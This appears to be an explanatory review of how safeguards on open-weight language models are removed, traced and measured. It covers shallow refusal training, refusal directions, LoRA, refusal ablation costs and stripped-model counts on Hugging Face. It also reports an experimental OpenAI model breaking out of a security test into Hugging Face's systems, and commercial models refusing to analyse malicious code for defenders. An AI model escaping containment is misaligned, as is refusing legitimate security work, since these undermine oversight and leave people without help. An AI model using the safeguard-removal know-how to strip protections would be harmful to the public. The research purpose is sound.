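A developer can learn a little more from published derivatives, the altered versions that users upload, because it can download them and test what has changed. This is a good way to find stripped versions that someone has shared. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag that names the parent model. By that measure, 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen models. But the method misses untagged uploads and any models that companies or criminals fine-tune and keep private. It also counts spam, to which Lambert and Brand mostly attribute one jump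 in June 2024.

Internet scans can find some of the machines that never report back to anyone. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default it answers only requests from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such open servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Only about 23,000 were persistently online, and 36 percent appeared just once. Some of those seen only once may have been home computers whose internet address changed between scans, which would make the total too high.

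The scan showed which models people had installed and how they had set them up. Nearly half the servers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code. At least 201 servers, about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only some of the instructions. The count would also miss many models whose refusals had been trained out, since they don't need such instructions. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not tell what kind of network 16 to 19 percent of the servers were on.

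A scan of this kind does not reveal prompts. It finds only servers that their owners have left open, often by mistake, so it misses well-secured company servers. It can also miss open servers if it checks only a program's default port, the numbered channel the program normally uses for connections. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a separate search that found about 10,600 servers, more than a quarter of them on other ports.

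These measures can also give quite different results for the same period. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek had 31 percent of the open-model tokens in January 2026, while Meta's Llama models had dropped out of the monthly top ten that Lambert and Brand could see. On the open Ollama servers, Llama was the most common family throughout the scan. Both results are probably right, since developers who pay by the token can easily switch to the newest large model, while people with modest hardware run small models and may leave them installed for years.

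Tse and colleagues also suggest studying abuse of comparable closed models, since people probably try similar things with open ones. Anthropic's cases are useful for this because they show, for example, that criminals use models to run whole break-ins as well as to write code. But these cases are a skewed sample, because the requests most likely to move to open-weight models are the ones closed providers are least likely to see. People who expect a provider to catch them may never open an account, and the platform in the chikungunya case sent other models the questions that Claude would refuse.

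That leaves incident reports, which someone can write only after noticing the harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by CAISI, lists poor sharing of incident information among the main obstacles to monitoring AI systems in general. With open-weight models, victims often also cannot tell which model was involved, because they have only its output, such as a fake bank email they lost money to.

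The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models takes these difficulties into account. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that would let an investigator trace the fake bank email back to the model. A common type uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, differently after each token, and the software that picks the next token slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the favoured tokens.

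For example, in an ordinary 200-token text, about 100 tokens will come from the favoured half by chance. If a watermarked model produces 140, the watermark is easy to detect, because fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts of that length would reach 140.

This watermarking method works well on a closed service, where the provider runs the software that picks the tokens. But someone who has downloaded the weights can use software that leaves out this step, as Casper and colleagues point out. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build the preference into the weights, so that the model produces marked text however people run it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes two ways to do this: training the model to produce the pattern or editing the weights directly.

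Anything that changes the weights can weaken a watermark in them. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards new examples, which normally do not contain the pattern. Suppose the model now produces 120 favoured tokens out of 200 instead of 140. Half of the excess over the 100 expected by chance remains, but a detector set to flag texts at 120 would also wrongly flag about one in 350 texts written by people. Merging, which combines the weights of two models without further training, dilutes the pattern in a similar way.

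*OpenMarkX* (2025) measured this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the share of marked texts that the detectors still caught when set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake.

| Change to the model | New watermark | Best earlier watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 43% | 22% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 17% | 8% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 28% | 14% |

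The new method is about twice as good as the earlier ones, but it still misses most marked texts in all three cases. Fine-tuning on maths is also an ordinary use, so a user could erase most of the watermark without knowing it was there. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after fine-tuning on instructions, a watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, which are what people mostly use chatbots for.

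Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, seems to be less of a problem. Casper and colleagues list it among the changes that can make a watermark undetectable, but both OpenMarkX and OpenStamp found that watermarks survived it. This helps developers because quantized models are common. On the servers that SentinelLABS scanned, 72 percent of the storage formats used only four bits per weight.

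Even an intact watermark identifies only the model, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same file. The investigator would learn that the bank email came from, say, a Llama model, which millions of people could have used.

Fingerprints identify a model rather than the text it produces. A developer can train a model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question, then put that question to a service it suspects of using the model. The developer can also add a faint pattern to the weights, but it needs a copy of the suspect file to check for the pattern. Neither method helps when the model runs on a private machine that the developer cannot reach.

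Fingerprints seem to survive ordinary changes better than watermarks do. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after quantization and fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. But that fine-tuning was not aimed at removing the fingerprint, as an attack by a company hiding its model's origin would be. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed such attacks in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

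Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other, even if the developer did nothing to prepare. A single comparison takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods, with potentially thousands of new models arriving every day. The methods also do not yet handle models merged from several parents.

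It is unclear how many developers use methods for tracing their released models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, and none of the reports mentioned one. The models may still have fingerprints, since a developer might have good reason to keep one secret.

### Privacy, and what closed providers miss

Many users choose open-weight models because the developer cannot see what they do with them. A provider that can find a virologist's grant application among its customers' requests can also read a company's plans or someone's questions about an illness. Governments can also request this material, and Anthropic notes that their requests may cover the content of conversations.

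Users may also lose control of what they send to a hosted model. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its answers as training data. It says the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and many came through routing services common in the United States and Europe. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account is not neutral. But if it is right, customers of the hosted versions could have avoided this by running the same developers' weights on their own machines.

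Closed providers can offer privacy too, but they lose some of their ability to monitor use. Under zero data retention, a filter can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot later read what the customer sent. Anthropic now argues that providing its most advanced biology abilities safely will require checks on who the user is and at least some data retention. A legitimate vaccine laboratory with confidential research would then have to choose between using the best closed model and keeping its work private.

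Restrictions on closed models also hinder people with legitimate requests. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

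Closed providers also have only a "narrow" view of how customers use their models, according to Tse and colleagues, even though they receive many requests. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese company used Claude to run fake users on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. Anthropic had all of those messages, but the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that the company was deceiving its customers or how it made money from them.

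A developer sees even less when the harm happens away from the computer. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic knows that the group test-fired a rocket and that the test apparently failed, because its members came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic saw little of the rest of the weapons programme.

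## Why can a little fine-tuning remove a model's safeguards?

Refusal training is the only safeguard that always comes with a downloaded model, and the developer cannot see what users do to the model. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training because both adjust the weights to make certain example answers more probable. A little fine-tuning is often enough because refusal training mainly changes how the model begins an answer and leaves most of what it learned before intact.

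### One objective for both sides

Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with the answer the model should give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express the goal as making a sum over all the examples as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(answer | request, weights)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the example answer. An answer with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

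The formula for the loss doesn't refer to harm. When the examples pair dangerous requests with refusals, the loss falls as the model refuses more, so replacing those refusals with helpful answers trains the model to refuse less. Many developers also train on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and swapping the marks reverses the effect of that method too.

The formula also has no term that protects earlier training. Fine-tuning starts from the developer's finished weights, but changing them does not raise the loss as long as the new examples become more probable.

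Removing refusals takes much less data than creating them. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but Qi and colleagues largely removed its effect from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hundred or fewer. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this property "elasticity", meaning that a far smaller data set can bring a model back close to its earlier behaviour. Part of the reason is probably that a developer has to teach the model which requests to refuse and which to answer, while someone who wants no refusals at all does not. The developer's model should refuse to help someone make a poison but still answer a chemistry student, however either of them words the question.

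### What the model still knows

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. A model that refuses to explain how a piece of malware works usually still contains the information.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning on small artificial tasks, where they could examine what a model had learned. Fine-tuning rarely changed the model's underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem lost, and the ability returned after a few more training steps on a related task. They warned that users could accidentally remove a safety wrapper in the same way.

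Artificial tasks are much simpler than conversation, but the idea has held up reasonably well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still describes safety fine-tuning as often a wrapper over abilities that remain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, finds the evidence compatible with this view in selected models, but cautions that it does not show that later training affects only style or always leaves the core of a model's reasoning unchanged. The wrapper account also applies only to knowledge the model has, so if a developer kept a subject out of pretraining, removing the refusals would not give the model that knowledge.

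### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a model's answer, which they call "shallow" alignment. They gave a Llama 2 chat model 330 harmful requests, and 96 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Some of the evidence comes from base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the test requests. When researchers made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal once one had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model more likely to start with one.

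The researchers then compared how safety-trained models and their base versions predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 model often continued it.

A small change to a model can be enough to reverse its refusals. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 95 percent of the time and with agreement 5 percent of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 19 to 1. To reverse them to 1 to 19, training has to change the odds by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. But language models work with the logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm only has to go from about +2.94 to −2.94, a change of 5.9.

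A model computes this log-odds figure in its last step by adding up thousands of products, each an internal number multiplied by a weight. If there are 4,096 products, shifting each by about 0.0014 in the same direction changes the total by 5.9. Fine-tuning readily produces coordinated shifts like this because it moves every weight it trains in the direction that lowers the loss. After the first few tokens, the rest of the response follows mostly from the model's ordinary tendency to continue what it has started.

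The training objective also concentrates the change at the start of the response. The less probable an example token is, the more strongly the objective pushes its probability up. If the model is choosing between two openings and the example uses the one that agrees to the request, the push on the log-odds is one minus the probability of agreement. The push is 0.95 when that probability is 5 percent, but only 0.05 once it reaches 95 percent. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples, the loss and the resulting changes were largest at the first few tokens.

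Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, partly because people who write training examples rarely start to help with a bomb and then refuse halfway through. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, a base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens add little to the loss and cause little change in the weights. The proof assumes that the model is almost certain of these later tokens. In the two Llama models measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around one half, so the measurements support a weaker version of the argument.

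Common training methods produce shallow refusals, but other methods can reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth alone is enough, because a model tends throughout an answer to continue whatever it has started.

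### A small part of the model's internal activity

While a model processes a request, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which change from layer to layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. For example, moving a point along one direction makes the model's output more formal.

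Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. When they suppressed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

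Later work has shown that describing refusal as "a single direction" is too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The directions for these kinds were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and changed mainly the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all the kinds share a core and that each also has features of its own.

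Five dimensions out of several thousand is still very few, so the correction does not suggest that refusals are much harder to remove. It does mean a model can lose one kind of refusal and partly keep another. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete or impossible requests.

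To refuse a dangerous request, a model must represent it as harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, call the second step "routing" and argue that fine-tuning damages it while leaving the first intact. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly all harmful requests then complied with 86 percent of them, while its accuracy on science questions fell by about 10 percent.

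In one part of the last layer, the sensitivity of refusals to small changes in the weights rose 11-fold, while that of science answers rose only 1.2-fold. The internal signal for refusing was still there after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying had become stronger. A few safety examples could restore the refusals, which suggests that the model still had some information about what counts as harmful.

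Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. For each of eight chat models, they built a simple classifier that used only the model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied these classifiers, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of the models. The classifiers worked almost perfectly on the activity at the last token of the request in every version, even one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests.

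The difference appeared a few tokens later, where the model computes the first word of its answer. In the versions that had become less likely to refuse, the classifiers' separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size, compared with 87 percent in the others. This fits the finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. But a classifier shows only that the information is present in the model, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the model uses it.

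The models that Cao and colleagues tested could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning, but they were much less likely to refuse the harmful ones. This corrects an earlier suggestion by Qi and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuned models might simply forget their safety training, as neural networks often forget one task when they learn another. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also treats the loss of safeguards as forgetting.

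### How LoRA makes fine-tuning small

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory because the training software has to store extra numbers for every weight it changes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them.

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces an original matrix W₀ with

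W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices that the software multiplies together. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 percent of the original count.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀ and can change every weight in it, but not independently, because each column of the correction must be a mixture of the same eight patterns. Hu and colleagues suspected that this would usually be enough, because a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs and adapting it takes only a simple change. On GPT-3, corrections of rank one or two were enough for the tasks they tried, although the full matrices had a rank of up to 12,288. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3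 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the correction took up only 35 megabytes.

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning. Later comparisons are a little less favourable to LoRA. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98 percent as much improvement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which full fine-tuning made changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction. LoRA can therefore fall short when a model has a lot to learn.

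LoRA seems to be enough to weaken refusals. If refusal depends on a few directions in the model's activity, a correction built from a few patterns should be able to change it. LoRA weakened refusals in 66 of the 120 versions that Cao and colleagues made with it, although all the training data were harmless. But LoRA does not weaken safeguards more than full fine-tuning does. With the same kinds of data, LoRA versions of a Llama 3.1 model complied with 34 to 59 percent of harmful requests, and fully fine-tuned versions with 54 to 84 percent. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA gave some protection at first, but less as the amount of training data grew. LoRA's main effect on safety is that many more people can afford to fine-tune a large model.

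A user can add the fine-tuning update BA to the original weights W₀ once and save the result as an ordinary set of weights, which runs as fast as the original. Anyone who downloads the merged file gets the altered behaviour and may not know that someone has changed the model.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless data also made them less safe, though not by as much as fine-tuning on harmful examples. They gave the example of a company that adapts a model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts its original safety training, and does not notice that the new version answers questions the original would have refused.

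The effect depends heavily on the model and the data. The next table, based on results that Qi, Panda and colleagues published a year later, shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Harmless training task | Llama 2 | Gemma 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
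| Solving school maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Llama 2 became much less safe after two of the three tasks, while Gemma hardly changed.

Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In seven of the models they tested, LoRA training on general or programming instructions with helpful answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions did so in only three of 42, all of them versions of the same model trained on maths. For example, a Llama 3.1 model originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on general instructions it began to list the steps, but after training on maths it still refused.

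Fine-tuning on general instructions may weaken refusals because nearly every example answer starts by helping, so training makes a helpful start more likely for all sorts of requests, including harmful ones. Maths solutions also start by helping, but the requests are so alike that the change may carry over less to other subjects. This explanation is plausible but does not cover every case, since one model did lose refusals after fine-tuning on maths.

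Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random starting point, compliance with harmful requests typically varied by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. A company that tests one version and then trains another on the same data cannot assume that the second is equally safe.

Some reports of accidental damage may be exaggerated. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and measured safety throughout. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and then less common. By the end, the two larger models were about as safe as when they started, and only the smallest was less safe on average. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous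 request with a single letter, which an automatic judge often labelled unsafe.

That error probably does not explain the results of Cao and colleagues, who put incoherent answers in a separate category and used two judges. For the LoRA versions, the judges agreed on whether the model had complied in 98.7 percent of answers. But Cao and colleagues trained on far fewer examples than Vishnubhotla and colleagues, so some of their models might have recovered with longer training. Fine-tuning can clearly weaken safeguards by accident, but it is hard to predict how much for any particular model and task. Deliberate changes remove safeguards more reliably. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, and none kept its safeguards under every change tested.

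When an organisation fine-tunes an open-weight model, the developer's safety tests may no longer apply, because they were run on the original. How much this matters depends on the product. An insurer whose model only sorts claims into categories can limit its output to those categories, so a lost refusal would do little harm. A school that offers students an open-ended chatbot should test the finished version on requests it ought to refuse, read a sample of the answers, and repeat the test whenever it retrains the model. A fine-tuned version that someone else has uploaded needs the same testing, since its maker may never have done any.

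Fine-tuning a closed model through an API carries the same risk, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo results show, but the provider's external safeguards can still catch some of the misuse.

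## What does removing safeguards cost, and how well does the stripped model work?

Removing the refusals from a large open-weight model costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars in computing, and the stripped version usually has about the same knowledge as the original. Most people who use a stripped version avoid this cost by downloading one that somebody else has made.

### What researchers have paid

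In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 using LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest chat model.

In September 2026, Anthropic did something similar to GLM-5.3, a far more capable model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The most effective one, which changed the weights, took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, according to the blogger Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. The altered model refused 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 percent for the original, and its score on science questions did not drop.

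Anthropic estimates that a practised team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. That estimate and Anthropic's own cost both work out at $2 per GPU hour, a plausible rental price. If the estimate is right, nearly three quarters of Anthropic's GPU time went on working out how to do the job. Neither figure seems to include labour. An engineer who costs $100 an hour would add another $4,400 in a little over a week, so for a beginner the labour could easily cost more than the GPUs.

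Fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Anthropic instead used a related technique called refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly and needs no example answers. It grew out of work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. Refusal ablation stops the model from using that part.

The rise from $200 to $4,400 probably reflects the size of the model more than the strength of its refusals. GLM-5.3 is much larger than Llama 2-Chat 70B, so every step needs more chips. The two teams also used different methods, so the rise doesn't show that safeguards have become harder to remove. On smaller models, removing safeguards can take only minutes and a few dozen training examples, according to AISI findings reported in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

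Running a large model soon costs more than removing its refusals. A practised team would spend $1,200 to remove them from a model of this size. Running the model continuously on eight GPUs, at $2 per GPU per hour, costs that much in 75 hours, or about three days.

Some attackers may not need to change the weights. Anthropic tried each technique 50 times, and one that only reworded the prompt worked in 64 percent of the runs. The version with edited weights complied in all 50. That is still consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 6 percent, so it does not conflict with the 2 to 12 percent that Anthropic measured on other requests. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work, but the editing undid whatever that work added to the model's refusals.

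### Does the stripped model still work?

A model that never refuses is of little use to an attacker if removing its safeguards has damaged its capabilities. Judging how useful the model is therefore requires measuring its remaining capabilities as well as its refusal rate.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what it takes to remove safeguards and how well the stripped models work. They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, fine-tuned models on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They made separate versions with refusal ablation, but not of the largest model, which their software could not handle.

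To measure compliance, they asked each version more than a thousand open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To measure knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test on the same subjects, with questions that are harmless in themselves. They counted whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, without requiring it to write one, so a refusal could not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

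The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the requests about biological weapons, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95 percent. Scores on the knowledge test hardly changed, as one would expect if refusal training leaves most of a model's earlier learning in place.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate how much dangerous help a user could actually get. The "safety gap" is the difference between this number before and after stripping. The smallest Llama model answered about 55 percent of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85 percent. Suppose stripping raises the compliance of both from 5 to 95 percent. The gap is then 0.90 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50 for the small model and 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 for the large one. It is wider for the large model because that model can answer more of the questions correctly once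 it stops refusing.

The real difference is probably greater. With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If a model guesses on every question it can't answer, a score of 55 percent means that it can answer about 40 percent of the questions, and a score of 85 percent means about 80 percent. On that scale the gap doubles, from 0.36 to 0.72.

Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Someone who tested only those versions would conclude that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest.

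However, the knowledge test missed some damage. Dombrowski and colleagues also had an AI judge rate the models' answers to 100 trivia questions. Fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Versions made by refusal ablation scored about the same as the originals, probably because ablation targets only refusal, while fine-tuning on 51 examples shifts the whole model towards one narrow style of answer. The results for GLM-5.3, which Anthropic also altered by ablation, fit this pattern.

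The researchers acknowledge that the multiplication assumes a model answers dangerous questions as well as harmless ones on the same subject. If it does worse on the dangerous ones, for example because their answers are rarer in its training data, the calculated gap is too large.

Hossain and colleagues, a team led from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, designed TamperBench to exclude modified models that had lost too much general ability. They applied nine kinds of change to each of 21 open-weight models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing, for a total of more than 7,500 attempts. From each set of 40 they kept the most harmful result, but only if the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 59 percent could fall to about 53.

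Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Attackers could push every model above 0.74 within the limit. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no special protection reached 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attack averaged 0.84 across the models, and plain LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples worked nearly as well, averaging 0.81. Harmless fine-tuning brought an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model to an average of only 0.35, compared with 0.85 for deliberate attacks.

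When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on damage to the model and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen3 model fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. It still scored as very harmful, but a model that has lost most of its general ability is unlikely to give an attacker much reliable help. Reports that give only a compliance rate can therefore overstate what a stripped model can do.

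Hossain and colleagues defend their use of a single ability test by showing that scores on other tests usually fall when the MMLU-Pro score falls. When a model lost at least a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, its scores in coding, maths, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. But these figures don't settle whether a model that keeps its MMLU-Pro score also keeps its coding ability, which is what an attacker cares about.

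The science questions, multiple-choice tests and trivia each require only one short answer, so they could easily miss a small loss that would matter in a long task. If removing safeguards lowered a model's success rate on each step from 99 to 98.5 percent, few short-question tests would detect the change, but the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would fall from 37 to 22 percent. An attacker could run the model again, so the loss would more often delay the attacker than stop them.

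Most of the TamperBench models are small, with up to eight billion weights. Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger ones, using only 64 harmful examples. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version under the same kind of attack. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Two models are limited evidence, but together with the GLM-5.3 result they give no reason to think that refusals are harder to remove from large models.

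The developer's own training can make a stripped model more useful, though not in every model family. After tampering, Llama 3 chat models refused about as often as the corresponding base models but gave somewhat more harmful answers, mostly because the answers were better written and more helpful. In the Qwen3 family, the chat versions ended up slightly less harmful than the base versions.

Some models refuse so few harmful requests that there is little to remove. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before it was altered and 0.90 afterwards. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous requests much more often than the rest of its family. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests but complied when the testers asked again. The cost of removing safeguards is a poor guide to how well such models are protected, since a user can often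 get a harmful answer without removing them.

### Why most users pay nothing

Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because others can download the result. If 1,000 people do, Anthropic's $4,400 figure comes to $4.40 each, and if 100,000 do, it comes to about four cents. The downloaders don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, and they don't have to pay any of the cost.

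Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, several weeks before Anthropic published its analysis. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found an altered version whose maker claims that it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The maker has an interest in reporting a low number, but this one falls within the range that Anthropic's researchers achieved.

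In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at the security company 10a Labs made a more detailed count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Among models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, they found 3,471 original stripped versions and 8,164 compressed (quantized) copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

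The originals and the compressed copies mostly come from different people. Garcia and colleagues counted at least 1,055 makers of originals, 61 percent of whom had published only one model. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, largely with semi-automatic systems that convert whatever models people request. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

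Stripping a model used to require some knowledge of its internal workings. In November 2025, a free program reduced the work to a single command. The number of new stripped versions published each month rose from about 89 before the release to about 338 over the following four and a half months, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. For a small model, the skill that Anthropic had to pay for on GLM-5.3 is now largely built into the software.

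These counts are approximate. Garcia and colleagues used an AI model to sort 17,727 candidates. It rejected 30 percent as false hits, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. Stokel-Walker's smaller total is based on labels, so it misses any stripped model whose maker did not label it as such.

Many of the models are also weak. Of the entries that Garcia and colleagues found, 41 percent had between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough for a home computer. Stripping a model of that size releases a much smaller amount of dangerous knowledge than stripping a large one, by Dombrowski and colleagues' measure. A single good stripped copy of GLM-5.3 could matter more than a thousand of a small Llama model, so the number of stripped versions is a better indication of how easy the process has become than of how much danger it creates.

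How well the removal works also varies. Garcia and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokhansanj (2025) in which stripped models complied with an average of 74 percent of unsafe requests. Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 complied with roughly 88 to 98 percent, if every non-refusal counts as compliance. Someone who picks a stripped version at random may get one that still refuses fairly often, but trying a different one requires only another download.

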